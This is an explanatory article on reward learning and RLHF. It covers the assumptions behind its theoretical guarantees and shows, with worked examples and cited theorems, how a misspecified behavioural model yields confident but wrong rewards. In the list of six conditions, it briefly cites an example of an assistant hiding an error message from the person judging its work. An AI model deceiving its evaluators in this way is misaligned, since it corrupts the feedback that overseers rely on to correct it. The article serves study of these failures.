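# When the assumptions behind a learned reward fail silently, and how to detect it

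## What does a reward-learning guarantee promise, and on what conditions?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's behaviour or judgements to estimate a rule for scoring outcomes. Engineers use it when they want a machine to pursue a goal that nobody can write down exactly, such as driving considerately or answering a question helpfully. The best-known of these methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, and the developers of Claude and Llama have used it too. Many reward-learning methods come with a guarantee, a theorem that bounds how wrong the result can be. Each theorem holds only under certain conditions, and when one of them fails, the method usually still returns an answer that looks as good as any other.

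### Rewards, policies and regret

A reward function gives a number to each outcome or response, with higher numbers for better ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). The reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation, such as "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise".

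Rewards arrive one after another, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes the later ones count for less. The discounted sum is the return:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a room that stays warm for three steps yields a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the heater comes on too late and the room is cold at the first step, the return drops to 1.71. Regret is how much true reward a policy loses, on average, compared with the best policy. The late heater's regret is 1.00. A learned reward can contain mistakes and still lead to no regret, as long as the mistakes never change which policy ranks highest.

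The setup is simpler for language models. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer counts as one action, and the answer gets a single score instead of a stream of rewards, so practitioners usually leave out discounting. A reward model is a neural network that produces such scores for text.

### What the data look like

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from demonstrations of its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a traveller who can take a direct train or a route with several changes, which is slightly faster if no connection fails. Suppose she takes the direct train. An analyst who assumes that she plans perfectly may conclude that she dislikes changing trains. Another, who assumes that she avoids plans in which a single mistake has serious consequences,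 may conclude that she only wants to arrive early. The analysts interpret the same journey differently because they use different behavioural models, meaning the assumed link between a person's reward function and what that person does or chooses.

RLHF mostly uses comparisons. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a soup recipe, sees two answers side by side and marks the better one. It can also use ratings, such as a thumbs-up on a single answer. Lambert describes three basic steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. In the last step, a penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from the starting model.

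None of these data contain the reward itself. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay on the foundations of the field, concludes that any method must therefore assume how the reward function relates to the data, and that nobody should expect this assumption to be exactly right.

### From scores to choices

A common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options exponentially more often, with a fixed level of noise. In situation s, a person takes action a with probability

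P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking a and acting as well as possible from then on. The number β sets the noise: near zero the person picks almost at random, and at large values almost always takes the best action.

For a choice between two scored options, the same idea gives the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that each option has one score and that the score difference fixes how often people prefer one option to the other:

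P(i over j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

Suppose one soup recipe scores 3 and the other scores 1. The difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.881, so the better recipe should win about 88 comparisons in 100. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same result because only the difference matters. The formula leaves out the noise level because we can't separate it from the scale of the scores using comparisons alone. For example, a gap of 1 with β = 2 produces the same choices as a gap of 2 with β = 1.

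In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This procedure is called maximum likelihood. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln P, where P is the model's probability for the actual choice. In the soup example, the loss is 0.13 if the person picked the higher-scored option and 2.13 if she picked the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) surveys a long line of statistical work proving that maximum likelihood finds the true scores when the data follow the Bradley–Terry model. The proofs do not establish that people's choices follow that model.

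### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees for finite data share a template:

If the conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most ε.

The error may be a distance between the learned and the true reward, or the regret of the policy trained on the learned reward. The tolerance ε shrinks as the amount of data grows. The number δ is the probability of drawing a sample in which people's clicks happen to be unrepresentative.

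The failure probability δ applies only when the theorem's conditions hold. With δ = 0.05, an engineer who is certain of the conditions can count on the learned reward being accurate with 95 per cent probability. One who gives the conditions an 80 per cent chance of holding can count on only 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 per cent. Neither more data nor a smaller δ will raise the 80 per cent.

### With unlimited data: comparisons fix the returns

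In Proposition 3.1 of *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an evaluator compares trajectories, which are courses of events from start to finish. She sees everything that happens in them and chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with returns in place of scores. Her choice probabilities over all pairs then determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one additive constant. The result goes back to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

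The proof has two steps. First, each choice probability p corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, because the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) equal β times that difference. Second, once all the differences are known, setting one trajectory's return to zero determines the rest. For example, a household robot might tidy a kitchen in three ways, A, B and C. If β = 1 and evaluators prefer A to B 88.1 per cent of the time and B to C 73.1 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 2 and 1. Setting C's return to 0 then gives B a return of 1 and A a return of 3, so the model predicts that evaluators will prefer A to C 95.3 per cent of the time. Adding 10 to all three returns changes neither the comparisons nor which policy is best on average.

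The returns are identifiable up to an additive constant, meaning that if the assumptions hold, unlimited data would determine them except for that constant. The step-by-step reward function is not identifiable, because different reward functions can produce returns that differ only by a constant. Potential shaping, for example, changes rewards in this way. This ambiguity doesn't change which policy is best in the same environment.

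The result depends on the exact form of the noise in the evaluator's choices. An evaluator who never makes a mistake reveals less than one who does. If she always prefers A to B and B to C, the data give the order of the returns but not the gaps between them. Suppose A returns 3 and C returns 0, so a coin toss between them is worth 1.5. The toss is better than a certain B if B returns 1 and worse if B returns 2, but a flawless evaluator ranks A, B and C the same way in both cases. Only a pattern of errors could distinguish the two cases, and only for someone who knows the law that the errors follow. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the structure of the noise and on infinite data, and they concede that real data are unlikely to meet such assumptions perfectly.

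### With finite data: a bound for RLHF

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, asked what a limited number n of comparisons can deliver. They assume the following:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and the answer. The feature vector has a length of at most L and the weight vector a length of at most B.
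- The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the same weights throughout.
- Prompts come from one fixed distribution, and the policy will face that same distribution.
- The comparisons cover the kinds of answer that the best policy would give.

Write θ for the true weights and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate. Their Lemma 3.1 is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ c × √( (d + ln(1/δ)) / (κ²n) + λB² ).

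Here c is a constant and λ a small smoothing term. Ignoring λ, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The factor κ (written γ in the paper, but not a discount factor) equals 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)), the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at a score difference of LB. If LB is 1, κ is about 0.2. If LB is 5, κ is about 0.007, and the bound requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy as when LB is 1. This is because when almost everybody picks the same answer, the votes carry little information about how much better it is.

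The double bars denote a distance that accounts for coverage by weighting each direction by how much the compared answers differed in it. Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, and both answers to every prompt in the dataset have the same length. The bound then tightly limits the error in the weight for accuracy but barely limits the error in the weight for length. If a policy learns to write very long answers, its estimated reward depends on the length weight, which no comparison in the dataset tests.

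To get from weights to regret, Zhu and colleagues use a pessimistic rule, which values each policy at the lowest reward still compatible with the data. The rule's regret is at most the right-hand side above multiplied by a term that grows as the best policy's answers move away from what the comparisons covered. In a small problem with four actions that meets all the modelling assumptions, they prove that the plain procedure (fit by maximum likelihood, then maximise) has an expected regret of at least 0.1 however many comparisons it gets, while the pessimistic rule's regret shrinks towards zero. A guarantee therefore covers one particular procedure, and a developer who changes the procedure may lose the guarantee even if every condition still holds.

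The theorem also does not cover reward models as they are commonly trained, because it assumes fixed features, while developers keep training the network that produces them. According to the paper, its pessimistic algorithm may not carry over directly to neural networks. For current reward models, the bound is therefore better evidence about which quantities matter than about how large the error is.

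Newer theorems relax some of this. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, dispense with pessimism by building in the penalty for drift that practitioners use anyway. Under that penalty the best policy can make no answer more than exp(η) times as likely as the starting model does, where η is larger the weaker the penalty. They assume that the true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is one of N candidate functions, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The regret, with the penalty counted in, is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of comparisons reaches

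6η × exp(2η + 1) × C × ln(N/δ) / ε.

The coverage coefficient C compares how often the starting model would produce each pair of answers with how often those answers appear in the data. It equals 1 when the two frequencies match exactly.

The number of comparisons needed depends much more on η and the coverage term C than on δ. With η = 1, C = 1, a million candidate rewards, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 20,300 comparisons. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises that only to about 25,000, while making coverage ten times worse raises it tenfold and setting η to 5 raises it to about 300 million. Strictly, C is infinite if the dataset lacks even one answer that the starting model could write, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. The formula also doesn't account for the possibility that the true reward is missing from the list of candidates, however many comparisons are collected.

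### Six conditions

In everyday terms, such guarantees depend on six conditions. One is that there are no unrecorded influences. The theorems above assume this without stating it, and their formulas have no term for the person who gives the label.

- A correct behavioural model. Standard IRL methods assume steady discounting and indifference to risk; people who are especially impatient about immediate delays, or who pay to avoid a gamble, break the assumption, as Skalse and Abate point out.
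- The right set of options and features. This fails when the analyst credits a person with choices she did not have, or when the features are so coarse that they merge answers which people tell apart, a case in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).
- A single score behind all comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact test: the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle. For the kitchen robot they do (2 + 1 − 3), but if A beat C only 73 per cent of the time, no three scores would fit.
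- Evaluators who see what matters. An assistant that hides an error message from the person judging its work breaks this one, in an example from Lang and colleagues. The learner needs a full view as well: in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), its mistaken beliefs about what happened add error terms to a bound of the Zhu type.
- No unrecorded influence on the labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine medical experts who both ask more specialised questions and like more jargon in the answers, in a dataset that does not record who is an expert. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the same worry about the conditions under which paid annotators work.
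- Coverage, the extent to which the training data include the kinds of outcome that the trained policy will produce. It fails when training pushes the policy towards answers unlike any that people compared, or when two features always occur together in the data, so that nobody can tell which of them people liked.

All six assume there is a preference to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, dispute this for part of the data, citing decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion about. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their stated preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two RLHF datasets and found inconsistency that leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority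 verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. That figure measures how much the target depends on the choice of annotators, but it doesn't show which set of verdicts is closer to what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably do rest on stable preferences, so their objection applies mainly to contested questions of value.

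## Why does a failed condition raise no alarm?

Maximum likelihood ranks the candidate rewards against one another but does not test whether the best one is any good. If all of them are wrong, one still ranks first, and the software prints scores and error bars for it as usual.

Suppose a canteen takes orders through an app that offers two dishes, with A always listed above B. Diners enjoy A less than B by 0.5 on the reward scale, so if they chose by enjoyment alone, they would order A about 38 per cent of the time. But they tend to tap the first item out of habit, which adds 1.5 to the log-odds of ordering A. The log-odds are then −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so diners order A about 73 per cent of the time. An analyst who fits the Bradley–Terry model, which has no term for habit, will conclude that A is better by 1.0, and the canteen will cook more of the dish that diners enjoy less.

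### The closest wrong candidate

Statisticians can describe exactly which wrong candidate wins. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a candidate predicts data from the true process. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is the candidate's probability for it, then

D = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

This is the average gap between the two log probabilities, with each outcome counted as often as it really occurs. It is zero if the candidate gets every probability right and positive otherwise.

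Suppose the analyst considers only two possibilities for the canteen, that A is better by 0.5 or that B is. The first predicts that diners order A 62 per cent of the time, and its divergence from the real 73 per cent is about 0.03. The second predicts 38 per cent, and its divergence is about 0.26. The second is the true reward, but it fits the data worse because the analyst combines it with a behavioural model that leaves out the habit.

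The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain why maximum likelihood picks the candidate with the smallest divergence. As data accumulate, a candidate's average loss per choice approaches its divergence plus the loss that even a perfect model would have because choices are partly random. This unavoidable loss is the same for every candidate, so the candidate with the lowest total loss also has the smallest divergence. In the canteen, the unavoidable loss is 0.58, and the two candidates have total losses of 0.61 and 0.84. An analyst who sees only the 0.61 can't tell how much of it comes from randomness and how much from a wrong model.

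White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) treats the general case. Under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to a well-defined limit, which may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. In a review of White's later monograph, Shalizi explains that work on wrong models often redefines "consistency" to mean convergence to the best approximation to the truth, so it helps to check which sense a guarantee uses.

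The closest candidate also depends on where the data come from. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a curve. For the curve y = x², the best line has a slope of 1 if the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 5 if they lie evenly between 2 and 3. A million more points between 0 and 1 would only make the estimated slope of 1 more certain. At x = 3 that line predicts about 2.8, while the curve is at 9. Similarly, two datasets of comparisons can lead to different learned rewards even if the people who made the comparisons have identical preferences.

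### Bayesian methods reach the same place

A Bayesian method gives each candidate a starting probability and updates it as data arrive. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. Even when every candidate is wrong, the posterior usually concentrates on one or a few of them.

Suppose the two candidates from the canteen start with equal odds, and 73 of the first 100 orders are for A. Each order for A multiplies the odds in favour of "A is better" by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, and each order for B divides them by the same factor. The surplus of 46 orders for A therefore produces odds of exp(23), or roughly ten billion to one, in favour of the wrong dish. The calculation correctly compares the two candidates under the assumed behavioural model. But their probabilities must add up to one, so whatever probability one candidate loses goes to the other, however poor that other candidate is.

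*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proved that under fairly general conditions the posterior shrinks to the candidate with the smallest divergence, which is also the limit of maximum likelihood. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) allows for ties, so the posterior is eventually confined to a set that can contain several candidates, and it need not settle within that set.

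Suppose the canteen's diners like both dishes equally and have no habit, but the analyst's list contains only a gap of 0.5 in one direction or the other. Both candidates are then equally wrong. After 10,000 orders, one dish can easily have 100 more orders than the other by chance, which gives odds of exp(50) to one in favor of a preference that nobody has. Later orders can reverse the result, with equally extreme odds for the other dish.

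### More data and the two kinds of error

The error in a learned reward has two parts:

estimate − truth = (estimate − closest candidate) + (closest candidate − truth).

The first bracket is sampling error, which arises because the analyst sees a limited number of choices. An error bar shows its likely size. The second bracket is misspecification error, which comes from the mismatch between the assumptions and the real process. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce it, and no standard error bar includes it.

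In the canteen example, the closest Bradley–Terry candidate puts A ahead by 1.0, but the true gap is −0.5, so the misspecification error is 1.5. After n orders, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√(n × 0.731 × 0.269), and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The results below assume the estimate is at its typical value of 1.0.

| Orders | Estimated advantage of A | 95 per cent interval | Standard errors between estimate and truth |
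|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 ± 0.44 | 0.56 to 1.44 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 ± 0.14 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 ± 0.044 | 0.956 to 1.044 | 67 |

The interval after 100 orders already excludes the true value, but it is wide enough that a cautious analyst might wait for more data. After 10,000 orders, the same wrong answer looks certain.

A wrong model can also give the error bar the wrong width. In an example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, the analyst estimates an average and assumes single measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, a nominal 95 per cent Bayesian interval contains the true average only about 49 per cent of the time. If the real value is 0.5, the interval almost always contains the true average but is wider than necessary.

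The usual repair is the sandwich estimator, which estimates the relevant spread from the data instead of relying on the model. This corrects the error bar around the closest candidate but doesn't change the distance from that candidate to the truth. In *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), the statistician David Freedman objected that the repair hardly matters if the model is nearly right. If the model is seriously wrong, he argued, the repair may improve the error bar, but the estimate itself is likely to be meaningless except as a description of the data.

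### Contrary evidence can pass for noise

Steinhardt and Evans argued early on, in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that a reward-learning method that only has to predict recorded actions can easily get the values behind those actions wrong.

In one example, an analyst watches Alice for nine days. Each day she either relaxes or works on a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and working gives her a reward of −1. Finishing the task gives her a reward R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. The analyst wants to infer R. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last possible day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

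Steinhardt and Evans ran two analyses of this record. The first assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to R being too small to justify the work, which would mean that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finished the paper on the ninth day, the estimate of R jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the analysis now attributed the whole record to heavy noise. The second analysis also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, an especially strong pull towards immediate comfort. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

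The example illustrates how a noise parameter can hide a contradiction. An analyst who stopped on day six would be confidently wrong about Alice, while one who continued to day nine would find a high noise level and could easily take it for a fact about her when the wrong model had caused it. The example can't establish how often such mistakes happen, since it is a single invented record and the second analysis did better because Steinhardt and Evans had included the right bias in it.

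Other parts of a model can also compensate for a mismatch. Steinhardt imagines shoppers who prefer cold drinks on warm days, in data that do not record the temperature. The fitted model may attribute this preference to a recorded feature that varies with the weather. Its estimates of people's tastes may become less certain, or the drinks' scores may move closer together so that noise can explain the switching. He expects a mixture of these effects in practice, and expects it to bias the inferred tastes systematically.

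### When a wrong model fits perfectly

In the original canteen, a Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 1.0 correctly predicts that diners order A 73 per cent of the time, so there is no misfit to absorb.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, provide a general way to describe such cases. A person with true reward R* behaves according to some real process g, so with unlimited data the learner observes the behaviour g(R*). The learner assumes a behavioural model f and returns a reward R̂ that would lead to the same behaviour under f:

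f(R̂) = g(R*).

Their definition of robustness requires R̂ to be close to R*. It also includes a range condition, which requires that f be able to produce every behaviour that g can produce. This condition is needed because if f can only produce behaviour that is always the same in the same situation, and the data come from someone whose behaviour varies, then no reward fits the data and the outcome depends on the details of the algorithm. Skalse and Abate (2023) had already imposed the same condition in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* so that their results would hold for all algorithms.

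When the range condition holds, some reward reproduces the observed behaviour exactly, whether or not f is right, so goodness of fit cannot reveal a wrong f. Even a specialised test can miss the error. White proposed tests based on the fact that two measures of the information in each observation agree when the model is correct. In the canteen example, both equal 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197 per order, although the learned reward has the wrong sign.

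Skalse and Abate point out that the condition holds automatically if f can produce any policy. Boltzmann rationality comes close to this when the reward function is unrestricted. Take any fixed way of behaving in which every action has some chance in every situation. Set

Q(s, a) = ln P(a | s) / β,

and let the reward for action a be Q(s, a) minus γ times the expected value, in the next situation, of the best Q available there. A Boltzmann-rational person with this reward would behave in exactly the given way. So if someone chose every action by rolling loaded dice, the method would still find a reward function that explained the rolls perfectly.

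If the candidate rewards are restricted, for example to those that depend on a few features, the data can contradict the model, but the restriction may exclude the true reward. A very flexible reward model, by contrast, can fit many kinds of human error as if they were preferences.

### Three classes of violation

If no candidate reproduces the true process in the situations that the data cover, the violation is visible in the existing data. If a candidate does reproduce it there but would predict incorrectly in situations that nobody has recorded yet, the violation is visible only in new kinds of data. If the candidate would predict correctly in every situation that anyone could observe, no data can expose the violation. Small changes to the canteen produce all three cases.

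Some failures can be detected in the data the analyst already has. Suppose the app shuffles the two dishes and records their positions. Diners order A 73 per cent of the time when it is at the top. When it is at the bottom, the habit works against it, so the log-odds are −0.5 − 1.5 = −2 and they order it only 12 per cent of the time. No single gap can predict both figures, but a standard fit to all the orders together still returns a gap of −0.30, with an interval of ±0.04 after 10,000 orders. The sign is now right, but the interval excludes the true value of −0.5. An analyst will notice the problem only after splitting the orders by position, and even that might not reveal it if there are few orders or the habit is weak.

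**This failure is visible only in new kinds of data.** In the original app, A is always at the top and the learned reward fits the data perfectly. It implies that diners would still order A 73 per cent of the time if the canteen moved A to the bottom. Trying this for a week would give a figure near 12 per cent. If the habit favours the top position equally in both layouts, the new data would also allow a repair, because the average of the two log-odds, 1 and −2, is the true gap of −0.5.

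Steinhardt and Evans describe a harder case, in which a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. It would fail badly if a short cut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person carries on with the task. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 per cent, but small errors elsewhere in it might push it below 99, and an analyst who selects models by accuracy would then choose the wrong one. They consider the reply that a model with the correct goal should also predict finer details of how the person works, and so be more accurate overall. They find this reasonable but not reassuring, because simple models of word sequences had predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure, even though linguistic theory favoured the latter.

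**Visible in neither.** Now suppose diners order dish A out of habit, wherever it appears on the menu. If A is worse by 0.5 but has a habit worth 1.5, the predicted orders in every layout are the same as if A were better by 1.0 with no habit. Adding more dishes doesn't help if each has its own habit. The log-odds between any two dishes would depend only on each dish's enjoyment plus its habit, so one score per dish, equal to that sum, would fit every comparison perfectly.

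Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of imagined circumstances, but it may be false, because addiction would lead to the same behaviour. They conclude that standard IRL algorithms would not recover his true values even from an endless series of random hypothetical scenarios. Theorists have since proved this kind of limit in more general form. People who judge such a case draw on what they know about addiction, which the record of Bob's choices doesn't include. Some researchers suggest relying on the choices people make after long reflection, but this adds an assumption about what reflection does, which the choices alone can't confirm.

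## How large an error can a small violation cause?

In the canteen example, the analyst's error was as large as the habit that caused it. A habit worth 1.5 shifted the estimated gap by 1.5, and a habit worth 0.01 would have shifted it by 0.01. If errors always scaled with violations this way, engineers could start with a rough behavioural model and expect the learned reward to improve as they refined the model.

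Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that under certain conditions a small error in the behavioural model used for IRL causes only a small error in the learned reward. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the learned reward almost worthless. Both results can hold because they use different measures of error and allow different sets of candidate rewards.

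### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one reward function from another can be a badly misleading way to judge whether they lead to the same choices. If one function gives tea 1 point and another gives it 100, with coffee at 0 in both, they differ by 99 points but lead to the same choices. If one gives tea 0.01 and the other gives it −0.01, again with coffee at 0, they differ by only 0.02 but lead to opposite choices.

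A useful distance should be small only when it is safe to pursue one reward in place of the other. It must therefore ignore changes that leave the ranking of policies alone. There are three kinds:

- Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.
- Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 4 and 6 are equivalent to rewards of 0 and 10.
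- Potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ(s) to every situation s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping adds γΦ to the agent's reward when it enters a situation and subtracts Φ when it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to γΦ and the two cancel. Over a whole course of events, only −Φ of the starting situation remains, which no policy can change.

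Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when some combination of these changes turns one into the other. The STARC distance builds on this fact. To compute it, one treats each reward function as a vector and finds the shortest vector that shaping and redistribution can produce from it. One then divides each of the two shortest vectors by its length, to remove differences in scale, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results.

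The STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 exactly when they rank them in opposite order. A reward that rates all policies equally is 0.5 away from every reward that does not. The distance also limits regret, the true reward an agent loses by switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly. This loss is at most a constant times the distance times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. There is a matching lower bound, so when the distance is large, some switch of this kind loses a substantial amount of true reward.

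### Errors that do no harm, and errors that do

Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance to quantify how close a robust model must bring the learned reward to the true one. A behavioural model f is ε-robust to a real process g if every reward that f fits to behaviour from g is within ε of the true reward. The same must hold when the behaviour comes from f itself, which excludes models that succeed only because g happens to avoid behaviours that f would match to rewards more than ε apart.

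The Boltzmann-rational model therefore tolerates a person's departure from it if and only if she behaves exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is within ε of hers.

A wrong noise level passes this test for any ε, because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards and so the STARC distance is 0. This result applies only to a noise level that is the same in every situation, not to a person who is careful in some situations and careless in others.

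An error in the discount factor is much more dangerous. In one example, three commuters can walk straight to the office, for a reward of 5, or go through a café. Mia likes both legs of the café route. Tess loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it, and Una feels the same way ten times as strongly. Their rewards differ by shaping at γ = 0.90, where Φ(café) is 0 for Mia, 100 for Tess and 1,000 for Una.

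| Commuter | Home to café | Café to office | Value of café route at γ = 0.90 | Value of café route at γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 2 | 4 | 5.60 | 5.64 |
| Tess | 92 | −96 | 5.60 | 4.64 |
| Una | 902 | −996 | 5.60 | −4.36 |

All three act with a discount factor of 0.90. At β = 1 they each choose the café route about 65 per cent of the time, so an analyst cannot tell them apart from records of their journeys. But suppose they are slightly short-sighted, and would want their days judged with a discount factor of 0.91. The café route is then still better for Mia, but walking straight to the office is better for Tess and Una. An analyst who assumes that people act with a discount factor of 0.91 concludes that the café route is better for all three, and is wrong about Tess and Una.

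The numbers illustrate an example in Skalse and Abate's appendix, in which a shaping term of x leaves behaviour unchanged at the rate γ₁ but shifts the detour's value by (γ₁ − γ₂)x at the rate γ₂. With a gap of 0.01 between the rates, Tess's term of 100 shifts the value by 1 and Una's term of 1,000 shifts it by 10. A smaller gap doesn't remove the problem, because a larger x can still produce the same shift.

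Theorem 4 extends this to every environment in which actions make a difference. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no ε below 0.5 is achievable. The proof shows that there are pairs of rewards, like Mia's and Tess's, that produce the same behaviour and are almost as far apart as two rewards can be. Any single answer must then be about 0.5 or more from one of them. Ignoring the data and rating all policies equally would do no worse by this measure. Such errors are hard to avoid, because studies of how people discount the future have produced a fairly wide range of estimates.

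Theorem 5 is the equivalent for dynamics, meaning the rules for what happens after each action. In one of the paper's examples, the learner and the person it observes have different ideas of how slippery a grid is. Consider someone who believes that a step to the right will take her right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3, and likewise for other directions. Here are two rewards she might have:

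- 3 for moving straight right, −3 for moving straight left, and 0 for everything else.
- −1 for moving straight right and 1 for moving straight left, with 2 for each rightward diagonal, −2 for each leftward diagonal, and 0 for moving straight up or down.

In both cases she expects an average of 1 from stepping right, −1 from stepping left and 0 from stepping up or down, so she behaves the same way. If the floor is firm, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. Because her behaviour is the same in both cases, an analyst who assumes she knows the floor is firm must be wrong about at least one of them. The theorem applies even if the assumed and actual dynamics differ for only one action in one situation.

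### Small changes in observed behaviour

Theorem 3 concerns any small error in the observed policy, including errors from seeing only a sample of it. A model is robust to such errors only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that this is never true of a continuous model, which is one where small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is a continuous model.

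The counterexamples are people who have very weak preferences. At β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.001 picks tea 50.025 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.975 per cent of the time. They behave almost identically, but the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1.

This is the least worrying of the three results. A person who is almost indifferent loses very little, on her own scale, when a machine gets her preference backwards. STARC does not show this because it removes the scale. Requiring rewards to have a certain minimum size would not exclude such people, because shaping can add large numbers to an almost indifferent person's reward without making her care any more. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof relies on rewards close to zero and that other assumptions about the true reward could rule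 out such rewards.

They argue that the results on discounting and dynamics cannot be avoided this way, because for every true reward there is another that fits the same behaviour and ranks policies very differently. This is only a claim about what is possible, and an analyst also needs to know how common people like Tess are. Her feelings about the two legs are very strong and almost cancel out. The smaller the discount error, the more extreme those feelings must be to reverse the ranking of the routes. Her shaping term has to exceed 64 when the error is 0.01, and 604 when it is 0.001.

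### When the error stays small

Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. They measure error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the reward by the squared distance between its true and estimated parameters. Their Theorem 2 shows that for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible real process that is arbitrarily close to the model but gives a squared error more than half the largest possible. The error is this large even though every recorded action is the person's most likely one under that process.

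In one of their examples, an analyst sees a person choose a single action on a scale from 0 to 1. A parameter θ describes her preferences. If θ is near 0 she prefers low actions, and if it is near 1 she prefers high ones. She picks 1, so the analyst infers that θ is close to 1. It is actually close to 0, but people with such a low θ greatly overrate actions in a tiny interval around the one she picked. The interval can be so narrow that the analyst's model is almost exactly right overall.

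Such a bias would have to affect exactly the actions that the analyst happened to record, but not the actions closest to them. Hong and colleagues reasonably consider this unlikely in practice, so they add a condition that excludes it, called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some constant c. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as a parameter rises, it can't become more likely again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

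If both the real process and the assumed model satisfy the condition, Theorem 3 of their paper gives

average squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

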